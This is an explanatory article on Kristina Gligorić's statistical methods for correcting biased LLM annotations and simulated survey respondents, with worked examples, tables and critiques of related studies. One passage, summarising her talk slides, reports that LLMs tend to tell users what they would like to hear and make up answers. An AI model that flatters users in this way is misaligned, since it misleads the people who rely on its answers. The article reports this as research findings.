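# Kristina Gligorić on using language models in place of human annotators and survey respondents

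## What Gligorić argues and the statistics behind it

Kristina Gligorić is a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who studies how social scientists can use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, without drawing false conclusions. She earned her doctorate at EPFL in Switzerland with Robert West and did postdoctoral research at Stanford with Dan Jurafsky, according to *Kristina Gligoric*, a profile by Rising Stars in EECS. During a Stanford fellowship in 2024–25, she worked on online civility and sustainable diets. She joined Johns Hopkins as an assistant professor in autumn 2025, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Kristina Gligorić*.

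### Why social scientists turn to LLMs

Many social science questions depend on text that someone must read and judge. To learn whether air pollution makes city dwellers less happy, a researcher can compare social media posts from polluted and cleaner places, but each post first needs a label, or annotation, for whether its mood is positive. Gligorić uses this example in the lecture slides *Bridging Human and LLM Annotations for Statistically Valid Computational Social Science*, along with a study of vaccine misinformation. In that study, the label records whether a post makes misleading claims, and the researcher wants to know whether people who see such posts report less intention to get vaccinated.

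Human labels are slow and expensive to collect because a reliable label usually combines several people's judgments, and experts cost even more. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which Gligorić co-wrote, describes surveys as the gold standard for finding out what people think and do, but also as costly, slow and hard to organise.

An LLM can label text quickly and cheaply without task-specific training. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* that LLMs have sometimes outperformed paid crowd workers. A researcher can also instruct a model to answer a questionnaire as a person of a given age, sex and income would, producing a "silicon sample" with no human respondents. But the output contains biases and factual errors, and small changes in the prompt can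 change it.

### Her position

Gligorić argues for using LLMs, but tells students in her slides that they "shouldn't replace real human data; they should complement it". The same sentence appears in Gligorić, Lee and Zrnic, *NLP for studying human behavior*, a lecture for a Johns Hopkins course. In her methods, a model labels all the texts or answers for all the respondents, and people supply a much smaller set of answers, which the researcher uses to work out how far off the model is.

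Gligorić writes that unless the researcher is willing to assume that the LLM is accurate, "there is no hope of reaching ...". Suppose a model labels 40% of a news archive as left-leaning. The true share is 40% if the model makes no errors, but it could be 32% if the model applies the label too freely. The researcher can't tell which is the case from the model's labels alone, and labelling a larger archive would not help.

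Some researchers prefer to test an LLM first and let it replace human annotators if it passes. In her slides, Gligorić discusses one such test, the "alternative annotator test" of Calderon, Reichart and Dror, which uses disagreement among human annotators as its standard. She grants that it makes a practical case, but objects that it sets no bounds on the validity of the conclusions.

Her papers also raise concerns that aren't statistical. Gligorić and colleagues warn that fully replacing annotators could harm the economy and worsen the exploitation of human labour, and that LLMs reflect the views of some demographic groups better than others. Krsteski and colleagues point out that paid survey respondents could lose income to LLM-generated answers. Neither paper measures these harms; each discusses them in a few sentences and cites other work. The concern about income also applies to Gligorić's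 own methods, which get the same precision from fewer paid human labels. Krsteski and colleagues accept this, and ask anyone who follows their guidelines to weigh the efficiency against the harm to people who rely on survey work.

### Bias, confidence intervals and coverage

The target quantity, written θ*, is the number a researcher wants to estimate. It may be a share, a mean or a regression coefficient, such as the effect of hedging phrases on how polite a request sounds. An estimate can differ from θ* by chance, because the study covers only a sample. It can also differ because of bias, an error that is in the same direction each time the researcher repeats the study.

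A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the ranges should contain θ*. Coverage is the proportion that actually do. For a share p computed from N labels, the usual interval is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / N )

This formula accounts only for chance. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the interval's width, whether or not the labels are right. If a model labels too many articles as left-leaning, it does so throughout the sample, so adding LLM labels narrows the interval without moving its centre closer to the true share. With an estimated share of 40%, the interval is about ±1 point for 9,500 LLM labels and ±0.1 for a million. If the true share is 32%, both estimates are 8 points too high and coverage is close to zero, although the larger study appears ten times as precise.

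### Prediction-powered inference

Gligorić's methods build on a framework by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the human labels to estimate the model's average error and then subtracts it. For a mean or a share:

corrected estimate = mean LLM label on the texts without human labels − mean of (LLM label − human label) on the texts with them

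On average, the first term equals the truth plus the model's bias, and the second equals the bias. Subtracting the second from the first therefore gives the truth on average, whatever the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and colleagues say that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. They contribute a general procedure that also covers medians and regression coefficients and treats the model as a black box.

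Suppose a researcher has 10,000 news articles and wants to estimate the share that lean left. People label a random 500 of them, and an LLM labels all 10,000. The LLM labels 40% of the other 9,500 articles as left-leaning. On the 500 that people also labeled, the LLM's figure is 41% and the human figure is 33%. The LLM's figure is 8 points higher because 12% of the 500 articles are false positives (the LLM labels them left-leaning but people do not) and 4% are false negatives (the reverse). Subtracting those 8 points from 40% gives a corrected estimate of 32%.

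The interval has to allow for chance in both terms:

± 1.96 × √( variance of the LLM's error / 500 + variance of the LLM's labels / 9,500 )

The LLM's error is +1 for 12% of articles, −1 for 4% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.154. The variance of the LLM's labels is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Combining the two gives an interval of ±3.6 points, compared with ±4.1 points for the 500 human labels alone, which have a variance of 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.221.

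| Estimate | Share left-leaning | 95% interval | Worth in human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM only | 40% | ±1.0 points | none: the estimate is biased |
| Human only | 33% | ±4.1 points | 500 |
| Corrected (PPI) | 32% | ±3.6 points | about 665 |

The last column is the effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision on their own. Here the LLM labels add the equivalent of 165 human labels to the 500. More LLM labels would add little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the estimate of the model's error, which is based on 500 articles. Even unlimited LLM labels would only narrow the interval to ±3.4 points, equivalent to using about 720 human labels.

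The example also supports Gligorić's objection to replacing annotators with an LLM because it passed a test of agreement. Agreement depends on the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, while the bias in the estimated share depends on the difference between them. This LLM agrees with the human label on 84% of articles and still overstates the share by 8 points. A worse model that wrongly labeled 16% of all articles positive and another 16% negative would agree on only 68%, but it would get the share exactly right because its mistakes cancel.

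### When the model is poor

Plain PPI can give a wider interval than using the human labels alone. Suppose the false positives were 20% and the false negatives 12%. The bias would still be 8 points and the corrected estimate still 32%, but the errors would vary so much from article to article that the interval would widen to ±5.0 points. The 500 human labels would then give only as much precision as about 340 would without the LLM.

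*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) addresses this by giving the LLM's labels a weight λ between 0 and 1 in both terms of the formula. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only human labels, and at λ = 1 it is plain PPI. Power tuning means choosing the λ that minimizes the variance. For the poor model the best λ is about 0.3, and the estimate from 500 human labels is then as precise as one from roughly 555 human labels alone. Tuning also helps the better model. With λ near 0.6 its estimate becomes 32.4% ± 3.1, which is as precise as one from about 870 human labels alone.

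Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed a parallel method for social scientists, called design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. In her lectures, Gligorić credits both this method and PPI for the same basic formula, and Krsteski and colleagues treat it as the case λ = 1. Gligorić's own method for labelling text, confidence-driven inference, keeps the tuning of λ and changes which texts people label.

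Some corrections of this kind are not always valid. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) used theory and simulated data to compare PPI with an earlier method by Wang and colleagues. PPI had valid coverage, but the earlier method had it only under very strong assumptions, such as the prediction model being exactly the true regression function. In that case, the uncorrected estimate is also valid.

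### What the correction assumes

The subtraction works only if the model's average error on the human-labelled texts matches its average error on the rest. Researchers can ensure this by choosing the texts for human labelling at random from the same population. If people had labelled only articles from one newspaper, on which the LLM overcounted by 2 points, the corrected estimate would have been 38%, and its interval would have missed the true share.

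Texts can have different chances of selection, as long as the researcher knows each chance and weights accordingly. A text with a one-in-five chance of selection counts as five texts in the correction. Gligorić and colleagues name two situations that break these conditions. The language may shift over time, so that the labelled texts no longer represent what the study is about, or some labels may be unavailable, for example in languages with few annotators.

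The model must also be independent of the human labels used to measure its error. If a researcher fine-tunes an LLM on the 500 labelled articles and then checks it on the same 500, the error will look smaller than it is on other articles. The human labels count as the truth, so a bias that the annotators share will also bias the corrected estimate. Where annotators disagree, it may be unclear what quantity is being estimated.

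PPI also does not prevent p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until a result comes out statistically significant. LLMs make this easy because rewording a prompt takes seconds. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, say that corrections, including Gligorić's, do not protect against it. They propose that researchers publish the whole analysis plan in advance and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

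Thomas and colleagues tested the idea with 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, in two tasks where they knew there was nothing to find. One task was to spot AI-written texts among peer reviews from 2020, before LLMs were widely available. There, 17 of 23 false findings disappeared when they ran the same set-up on the next model. The other task was to compare the calories in two days of food diaries, and 32 of 44 false findings disappeared. The evidence is weaker than those proportions suggest, because some of the findings that disappeared were probably noise that would have gone away in any repetition. Each task had only 100 items, and in the diary task they counted a result of 53% as a false finding when the truth was 50%, although a conventional significance test would have required 59%.

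### How common uncorrected use is

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) searched five databases and reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that test LLMs as annotators for social science or give guidance on using them. Of these, 85 recommend LLM annotation, at least under certain conditions, and 48 of the 85 disregard validation of the model. Only a handful mention that labelling errors can lead to false conclusions in later analysis. The two that propose a correction are by Egami and co-authors and by Gligorić and co-authors. The review covers benchmarks and guidance, so it describes the advice social scientists receive, which may differ from what they do.

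*Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examines how researchers use LLMs in practice, based on 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 27 prompted an LLM to measure a social concept, with 50 measurement tasks between them. Forty-seven tasks involved labelling, and three simulated survey participants. In most cases, the researchers used the LLM's output in their main analysis. They reported no validation for eight tasks, in six papers. Other checks were slight, such as one that compared the LLM with human labels on 50 of 68,000 posts.

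The numbers are small because the practice was new, and Desai and colleagues expect many more such papers. Their count also covers validation, which is a weaker safeguard than correction. A researcher who reports 84% agreement and then analyses the raw LLM labels has validated the model but has not removed the 8-point error.

Desai and colleagues have doubts about correction too, writing that the improvements tend to be small and are not guaranteed in a particular study. That is a fair warning for a researcher who would otherwise use human labels alone, because the LLM can add only precision, and how much it adds depends on how good its labels are. A researcher who would otherwise have published the LLM-only estimate could gain much more, because the correction removes the bias even when the model is poor.

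## Labelling text: politeness, climate headlines and political leaning

Confidence-driven inference (CDI), Gligorić's method for labelling text, changes how researchers choose texts for people to label. Plain PPI chooses these texts at random, so people spend much of their time on texts that the model labels correctly. Gligorić and colleagues instead prompt the model for a confidence score for each label, and send people more of the texts that it seems likely to have mislabelled.

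### How the method works

CDI starts by prompting a model twice for each text, first for a label, such as polite or impolite, and then for the probability that the label is right, as a number between 0 and 1. The second prompt includes the text and the model's first answer. A model also assigns internal probabilities to the words it produces, but training on human feedback can make these overconfident, so Gligorić and colleagues use the probability the model states in its answer.

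People then label a first batch of texts chosen at random. The researcher uses the human label, LLM label and confidence score for each of these texts to fit a second, much smaller model that predicts the LLM's squared error from its confidence. With yes-or-no labels, the squared error is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the prediction is the chance of a mistake. Each remaining text i gets a probability πᵢ of being labelled by a person, proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error and scaled to fit the budget. The researcher refits the error model after every 50 or 100 new human labels.

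In the earlier example of 10,000 news articles, the LLM was wrong on 16%. Suppose its confidence separates an easy half, with 4% errors, from a hard half, with 28%. The square-root rule assigns about 137 of the 500 human labels to the easy half and 363 to the hard half. This cuts the variance of the corrected estimate by about a sixth compared with random selection, which would need about a fifth more human labels to match it.

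Hard texts are now overrepresented among the human-labelled ones, so each has to count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. For a mean or a share of n texts, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/n) × Σ [ λĤᵢ + (Hᵢ − λĤᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ ]

Here Ĥᵢ is the LLM's label, Hᵢ is the human label, and ξᵢ is 1 if people label text i and 0 otherwise. Because ξᵢ is 1 with probability πᵢ, the ratio ξᵢ/πᵢ is 1 on average. The two λĤᵢ terms therefore cancel on average and leave Hᵢ. This holds no matter how bad the LLM's labels or confidence scores are, as long as every text has some chance of being selected for human labelling.

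For example, the LLM might label an article left-leaning (1) when people would not (0). Suppose the article has a 20% chance of being selected for human labelling, and λ = 1. It adds 1 to the sum if people don't label it and 1 + (0 − 1)/0.2 = −4 if they do. Its average contribution is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0, which is the human label. The gap between 1 and −4 makes the estimate less precise, and a higher chance of selection would shrink this gap. An article that the LLM labels correctly adds the same amount whether or not people label it, so a human label doesn't improve the estimate there.

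Power tuning then sets λ, which is higher when the LLM's labels track the human ones more closely. The 90% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.64 standard errors.

### Five estimates with GPT-4o

Gligorić and colleagues tested CDI on three public datasets in which people had already labelled every text. They hid the human labels, revealed about 500, and checked whether each method's 90% interval contained the value computed from the full set of labels. They repeated this 100 times for each of five target quantities, using OpenAI's GPT-4o without examples in the prompt.

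The first dataset has 5,480 requests posted on Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. The quantities to estimate are two logistic regression coefficients, which measure how hedging ("I suggest...") and first-person plural words ("we", "our") relate to whether a request seems polite. The second dataset has 2,300 news headlines that agree with, disagree with or are neutral toward the view that global warming is a serious concern. The quantity to estimate is an odds ratio comparing the odds of agreement in headlines with and without affirming words such as "expert" or "proven". The third has 2,000 news articles, and the quantities to estimate are the shares that lean left and right.

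The plain correction in the table uses randomly chosen texts and fixes λ at 1. Gains are increases in effective sample size over 500 human labels alone.

| Target quantity | LLM-only coverage | Gain, plain correction | Gain, CDI | CDI coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging and politeness | 52% | −17% | +30% | 95% |
| First-person plural and politeness | 69% | −8% | +319% | 94% |
| Affirming words and climate stance | 0% | +14% | +103% | 96% |
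| Share leaning left | 2% | +21% | +30% | 97% |
| Share leaning right | 90% | +61% | +64% | 91% |

The LLM-only estimate was acceptable for one of five quantities. CDI reached the target coverage every time. It needed about 250 human labels to match the precision of 1,000 for the first-person plural coefficient, and about 750 for the share leaning left.

### How a model that agrees with people can reverse a finding

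The LLM-only result was worst for the climate headlines, even though GPT-4o agreed with human annotators more on these than on the other two datasets. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57 for the headlines, 0.43 for political leaning and 0.39 for politeness. The headline annotators agreed with one another at between 0.54 and 0.64, so GPT-4o was within the human range. But its labels gave an odds ratio above 1, meaning that headlines with affirming words more often express the view that warming is serious. The human labels gave a ratio below 1, which means the opposite.

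An odds ratio compares two groups of texts, so it goes wrong when the model errs differently in each. Gligorić and colleagues do not report which headlines GPT-4o mislabelled, but invented figures show how a reversal can happen. Suppose the model tends to take words like "proven" as a sign of concern about warming, even when a sceptical outlet uses them:

| Headlines | Agree (human labels) | False positives | False negatives | Agree (LLM labels) |
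|---|---|---|---|---|
| With affirming words | 40% | 15% | 3% | 52% |
| Without affirming words | 50% | 4% | 10% | 44% |

The human labels give an odds ratio of (40/60) / (50/50) = 0.67, but the LLM labels give (52/48) / (44/56) = 1.38, which reverses the direction of the association. If the two groups are the same size, the LLM labels match the human labels on 84% of headlines, with a kappa of 0.68, and put the overall share at 48% instead of the true 45%. Most researchers would not be worried by these figures. A correction avoids the reversal by using the human labels to measure the error in each group, which is +12 points in one and −6 in the other.

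### Where the gains come from

CDI differs from the plain correction in how it selects texts and in tuning λ. Gligorić and colleagues did not test random selection with a tuned λ, so the main results do not show how much the confidence scores contribute. In a robustness check on the headlines, they added random noise to the confidence scores until the scores barely distinguished right labels from wrong ones. CDI's gain fell only from 43% to 41%, while the plain correction lost 3% in the same run. This is evidence, as they say, that CDI tolerates poor confidence scores, but it also suggests that tuning λ produced nearly all of the gain.

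The 319% gain probably has little to do with the LLM either. For regression coefficients, CDI multiplies each text's selection probability by a measure of how strongly the text can influence the coefficient, which favours texts containing a rare phrase. If one request in ten contains the phrase, a random 500 will include about 50 with it and 450 without. Choosing 250 of each gives roughly the precision of 1,400 random labels, a gain of almost 180% without an LLM. The results with the older GPT-3.5 fit this explanation. Its gains for the two politeness coefficients were almost the same as GPT-4o's, at 32% and 321%. Its other three gains were smaller than GPT-4o's, with the gain for the share leaning right at 23% instead of 64%.

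The size of the gains is also uncertain. With 500 human labels, the gain for climate headlines is 103% in the main results but 43% in the noise check. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is far larger than the 13-point standard deviation between trials. An appendix run described as the hedging coefficient shows a gain of 248% with 1,100 human labels, compared with 30% with 500 in the main results. The run is probably misnamed, because its other figures closely match those for the first-person plural.

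GPT-4o's training data may also have included these public datasets and their labels, which would make the model more accurate on them than on new texts. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, reduced this risk by testing GPT-4 on 27 labelling tasks from password-protected or privately shared datasets. Its median accuracy was 85%, but on nine tasks it missed more than half of the positive cases, produced more false positives than true positives, or both. CDI's intervals would remain valid on tasks like these, but the LLM's labels would narrow them less.

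### Whether CDI can be worse than human labels alone

According to the abstract of the CDI paper, the method guarantees conclusions "no less accurate than if we only relied on human annotations". In her lecture, Gligorić similarly presents a theorem that the tuned estimate has a lower error than the human-only one. But in the paper's discussion section, she and her co-authors concede that badly chosen selection probabilities could make CDI less accurate than human labels alone.

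The two statements use different comparisons. Power tuning can set λ to 0 and ignore the LLM's labels, so bad labels do no harm. But by then people have already labelled texts chosen with unequal probabilities, and λ cannot change that selection. Suppose half of 10,000 texts had a 1% chance of selection and the other half 9%, but the LLM's errors were equally common in both. If its labels were also useless, the 500 human labels would be only as precise as about 180 chosen at random. The interval would still be valid, but much wider than if all 500 had been chosen at random.

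How likely this is depends on whether stated confidence tracks accuracy. It did in all three of Gligorić's datasets. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed, and *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) says calibration varies with the model, the task and the prompt. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) reports that confidence was a useful signal in 1,097 records of laboratory tests. At most 5% of high-confidence labels disagreed with the reference labels, compared with 33% of medium-confidence labels from Claude and 100% of those from GPT-OSS 20B. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) contrasts a well-calibrated run with an overconfident one, in which the model's confidence could not be used to identify the problem cases.

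Overconfidence alone does little damage, because CDI learns from human labels how confidence relates to error. If a model has 95% confidence in every label, the predicted errors are all the same and texts are selected at random. The danger is that the error model learns a false pattern from a small first batch. Mixing in some random selection is a simple precaution that keeps any text from having a tiny chance of being chosen.

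Researchers who label in batches may also be tempted to stop as soon as the interval looks narrow enough. Ordinary intervals generally lose their guarantee when the decision to stop depends on the results. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals for a mean that remain valid under such stopping. A CDI user can avoid this problem by fixing the budget in advance.

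### An independent test on 2,361 hypotheses

In a much larger test, Baumann and colleagues collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 tasks, and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. For example, they tested whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they checked whether a regression on LLM labels led to the same conclusion, at the 5% significance level, as a regression on human labels.

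GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Baumann and colleagues average the error rates for the two kinds of case, which gives 31% for GPT-4o, about the same for the other leading models and 50% for the smallest model. Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a difference and its direction, the estimate of its size was off by 41% on average.

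Here too, high agreement did not prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, a model and prompt scored 0.93 out of 1 on F1, a common accuracy measure, but still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Tasks on which people agreed more closely did not produce fewer wrong conclusions. Models that passed the alternative annotator test, the agreement test that Gligorić criticises in her lecture, could still distort the regressions.

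The newest models in the study date from 2025, and later ones probably make fewer labelling errors. It is unclear how many fewer, since moving from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one lowered the error rate only from 37% to 32%.

Baumann and colleagues then added human labels and compared ways of using them. Replacing some LLM labels with human ones, without a correction, left the false positive rate at 30% or more. CDI lowered it to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, while 100 human labels alone gave about 10%. Baumann and colleagues nevertheless conclude that 100 human labels control false positives better than the correction methods do, which seems inconsistent with these figures.

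More seriously, the corrections, CDI included, raised the share of real differences that went undetected by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. The uncorrected mixture detects more real differences partly because it declares so many differences overall. Any valid method will miss many real differences when it has few human labels. For example, with 100 human labels split evenly between two groups with true shares of 40% and 50%, a standard test detects the difference only about 17% of the time. Baumann and colleagues call the trade-off a statistical necessity, not a failure of the methods. They advise using the uncorrected mixture when missed effects matter most, but this is risky because a researcher cannot tell the extra real findings from the false ones.

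The comparison with human labels alone is harder for Gligorić's side to answer. With 1,000 human labels and no LLM, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower on average than for any method that used an LLM. Power tuning should prevent LLM labels from making results worse, but this is guaranteed only for large samples. Baumann and colleagues split schemes with up to 48 categories into yes-or-no questions, so a sample could contain very few positive cases to estimate λ from. When the calculation failed, they set λ to 0. They also describe selecting texts by predicted error, but don't mention the extra factor for regression coefficients that probably produced CDI's largest gain. Random, low-confidence and CDI-style selection performed about equally well in their test, which fits Gligorić's own noise check, where confidence contributed little.

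These explanations are plausible, but nobody has shown that they account for the whole gap. The test gives little reason to add an LLM when a researcher can afford 1,000 human labels and wants to know whether two groups differ. However, Baumann and colleagues found that labels from a strong model can reduce errors when very few human labels are available.

Gligorić, Zrnic and Lee gave feedback on drafts of the study by Baumann and colleagues. Gligorić now teaches it in a lecture, under the open question "What are good scientific practices?", next to a list of the choices every LLM user makes about models, prompts and settings. In the study, for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Like Thomas and colleagues, Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistration, and they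 also ask researchers to report every combination they tried.

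## Simulating survey respondents: diet, living standards and the Supreme Court

An LLM labelling a text has most of what it needs in the text itself, but when it answers a survey question in someone's place, it has only a description of that person and must guess the rest. Political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues popularised such simulated respondents, known as silicon samples, in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short backstories modelled on respondents to a US election survey. According to *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the model's answers closely matched how real groups of voters had split.

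In *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, slides for an April 2026 talk, Gligorić gives three reasons to doubt simulated responses. LLMs make members of a group sound more alike than they are. They invent answers, which shift with the wording of a question and the order of its options. They also tend to tell users what they would like to hear. Choi and colleagues add an audit of ChatGPT's answers to questions from the same election survey. The answers varied too little, and about a third of the effects were in the wrong direction.

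### Three questions and four ways to simulate the answers

Krsteski and colleagues tested how far a small human sample can correct such errors. Their first dataset comes from NHANES, the US government's health and nutrition survey. About 8,500 people listed everything they had eaten in the previous 24 hours, and most of them did so twice. The goal is to estimate mean daily energy intake, which was 1,766 kcal.

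The other two questions come from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a standing panel of about 10,000 US adults. One asks whether people's standard of living is better or worse than their parents' was at the same age (691 respondents). The other asks how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major decisions (643 respondents). The target for both is the mean score on the answer scale.

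Two of the four simulation methods change only the prompt. One gives the model a person's demographic profile, and the other adds a description of the person's habits, which a second LLM writes from their earlier answers. The other two methods fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples from either earlier waves of the same survey or SubPOP, a collection of 3,229 American Trends Panel questions with the answers of 22 subpopulations.

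Krsteski and colleagues used four small models: GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then compared real and simulated answers for 100 people and used the difference to correct the estimate. The table gives averages over the three questions from the October 2025 preprint. Error is the distance from the true value, as a percentage of that value.

| Simulation method | Error, uncorrected | Error, tuned correction | Gain in effective sample size |
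|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 56% | 4.3% | 4% |
| Profile and past habits | 51% | 5.4% | 7% |
| Fine-tuned on earlier waves | 35% | 2.8% | 2% |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 86% | 3.5% | 1% |

The preprint's abstract gives the error of uncorrected simulation as 24–86%, but the 24% is the error of a baseline that doesn't use an LLM. For diet, this baseline reuses people's answers from the previous day, and for the other two questions it picks answers at random. On average, it had a lower error than all four uncorrected simulations.

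The percentage errors for the Supreme Court question may be miscalculated. With a true mean of 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 4, no estimate can be more than 72% off, yet the appendix lists an error of 73.5% for one fine-tuned model. Random answers should be about 30% off, but the baseline's error is 62%. Both figures would make sense if the true mean were near 1.5, so the calculation may have reversed the scale. That would inflate the percentages, because a half-point mistake is a 14% error when the mean is 3.57 but a 33% error when it is 1.5. The problem does not affect the diet results, where uncorrected errors ranged from 7% to 181%.

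### Why the simulated answers add so little

The fall in error from 35–86% to 3–5% comes mostly from the 100 people's answers. Power tuning gave the simulated answers an average weight λ of only 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates stayed close to the plain human average. The main results table does not show the error of the 100 human answers alone, but it can be estimated from the gain in effective sample size. A 7% gain shrinks the typical error by about 3%, so if the corrected estimate is usually 5% off, an estimate from the 100 people alone would be about 5.2% off.

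Krsteski and colleagues give a condition for when simulated answers help:

λ² Var(ŷ)/N + Var(y − λŷ)/n < Var(y)/n

Here y is a person's real answer, ŷ is the simulated one, n is the number of people who answered, and N is the number for whom the researcher has only a simulated answer. The right-hand side is the variance of the estimate from human answers alone. The first term on the left is small when N is large, and a large N is easy to get because a simulation needs only a person's characteristics. The comparison then depends mainly on whether subtracting λŷ makes the real answers less variable.

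Simulated answers increase the effective sample size only if they track differences between people's real answers. With unlimited simulated answers and the best λ, the gain is ρ²/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers across people. A correlation of 0.35 increases the effective sample size by 14%, and a correlation of 0.7 nearly doubles it. A simulator that gives everyone the true population mean would be useless for this purpose, while one that adds exactly 1,000 kcal to everyone's true intake would be perfect, because the correction removes a constant error.

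This explains why the simulation that improved precision most was among the least accurate on its own. For diet, the prompts with past habits were 82% off before correction but gave the largest gain, 14%. The model fine-tuned on earlier waves was only 7% off but gave a gain of 3%. In 15 of the 42 combinations of model, method and question, the gain after tuning was exactly 1.0%, the lowest tuned gain in the appendix, which suggests that tuning had given the LLM's answers almost no weight. Without tuning, at λ = 1, adding the simulated answers reduced the precision of the 100 human answers to what 57 to 68 would have given alone, depending on the method.

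A much larger study found a similar limit. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the "mixed subjects design" of Broska and co-authors, which applies PPI to experiments. Broska's team added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, so it took about 78 simulated decisions to replace one human decision. By the same formula, adjusted for the finite number of simulated answers, this gain also corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

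### How to spend 1,000 human answers

A researcher with a fixed number of human answers can use some to fine-tune the model and the rest to correct it, but cannot use the same answers for both. Krsteski and colleagues tested five ways of dividing 1,000 NHANES answers, repeating each 100 times. The error was lowest with 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. Larger shares for fine-tuning increased the gain in effective sample size, but also increased the error and the uncertainty about the gain.

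They conclude that most of the budget should go to correction, whereas the common practice is to spend it all on fine-tuning. The results they describe don't show whether any of it should go to fine-tuning. If 200 of 1,000 human answers are used for fine-tuning, the LLM has to add 25% to the effective sample size of the remaining 800 to match 1,000 answers with no LLM. In the main tests, the models fine-tuned on earlier waves added 1–3%, and gains shrank as the number of human answers grew from 50 to 200. A survey that already has earlier waves can fine-tune on those without using any new answers. New answers are probably more useful as ordinary survey data, unless the researcher also wants a good simulator for follow-up questions.

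### What a corrected mean leaves wrong

Correcting the population mean can still leave errors in the estimates for individual groups. Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the simulated diets from one fine-tuned model by the same amount, so that their average matched the corrected estimate, and then measured the error in seven subgroups. It fell in six, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but rose for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. A single shift cannot correct both groups when the model's error differs between them. Correcting women and men separately would avoid this, but each correction would then use only about half of the human answers.

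Individual answers are even less accurate. Simulated intake differed from a person's real intake by an average of 815 kcal with the best method and 1,418 kcal with the worst, compared with a mean intake of 1,766 kcal. Among white women aged 66–70 who weighed 60–70 kg and had no special diet, real intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 kcal. These women share the same profile, so a model given only that profile cannot distinguish them. Some of the variation is from day to day, so even a much longer profile would not explain it.

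Choi and colleagues tested the same correction on a different problem. In a South Korean survey from May 2020, 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. Choi and colleagues kept the answers of 74 people as a pilot sample and tried to recover the other 1,392 people's answers by prompting, fine-tuning or correction.

The true mean for the false claims was 2.04. Correction moved the worst prompt's estimate closer to it, from 1.77 to 2.12, but moved a better prompt's estimate further from it, from 2.01 to 2.12. They conclude that correction helps when the simulator is far off and can hurt when it is already accurate. That is correct in hindsight, but a researcher with only the pilot cannot know which prompt is accurate. All four prompts gave almost the same corrected estimates, 2.11–2.12 for false claims and 3.07–3.09 for true ones, which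 suggests that the correction mostly returned the average of the 74 people, including its chance error.

Their other objection, that the correction produces only one number per question, is harder to dismiss, because many researchers want to know how answers relate to age, education or trust in intuition. The best simulator of these relationships was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that Choi and colleagues had fine-tuned on the pilot to choose among the answer options. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 1 means that the simulated relationships match the real ones in direction and size. Among conservatives it scored only 0.40, although that figure is very uncertain because it is based on 215 people. A second version, fine-tuned on the same 74 people to write out its answers as text, scored 0.60, below the 0.80 for a prompt that asked about one claim at a time. Each result comes from one pilot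 sample and one training run.

PPI can correct a regression coefficient as well as a mean, so a researcher could correct each relationship directly, though Choi and colleagues did not try this. But as Krsteski and colleagues acknowledge, every new quantity needs its own correction, and the simulated answers stay as biased as before. Correction also fails if the model has memorised the pilot answers, because its measured error on those 74 people is then zero and the "corrected" estimate is the model's own average.

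### Simulation before the survey

Gligorić presented the diet results to an audience that runs official surveys. She spoke at AI Day for Federal Statistics in Washington on 30 April 2026, which the Committee on National Statistics hosted, according to the National Institute of Statistical Sciences' *AI Day for Federal Statistics 2026 Highlights Expanding Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She reported an error below 5% and a gain in effective sample size of about 15%. That gain is close to the best case in the preprint, not the average.

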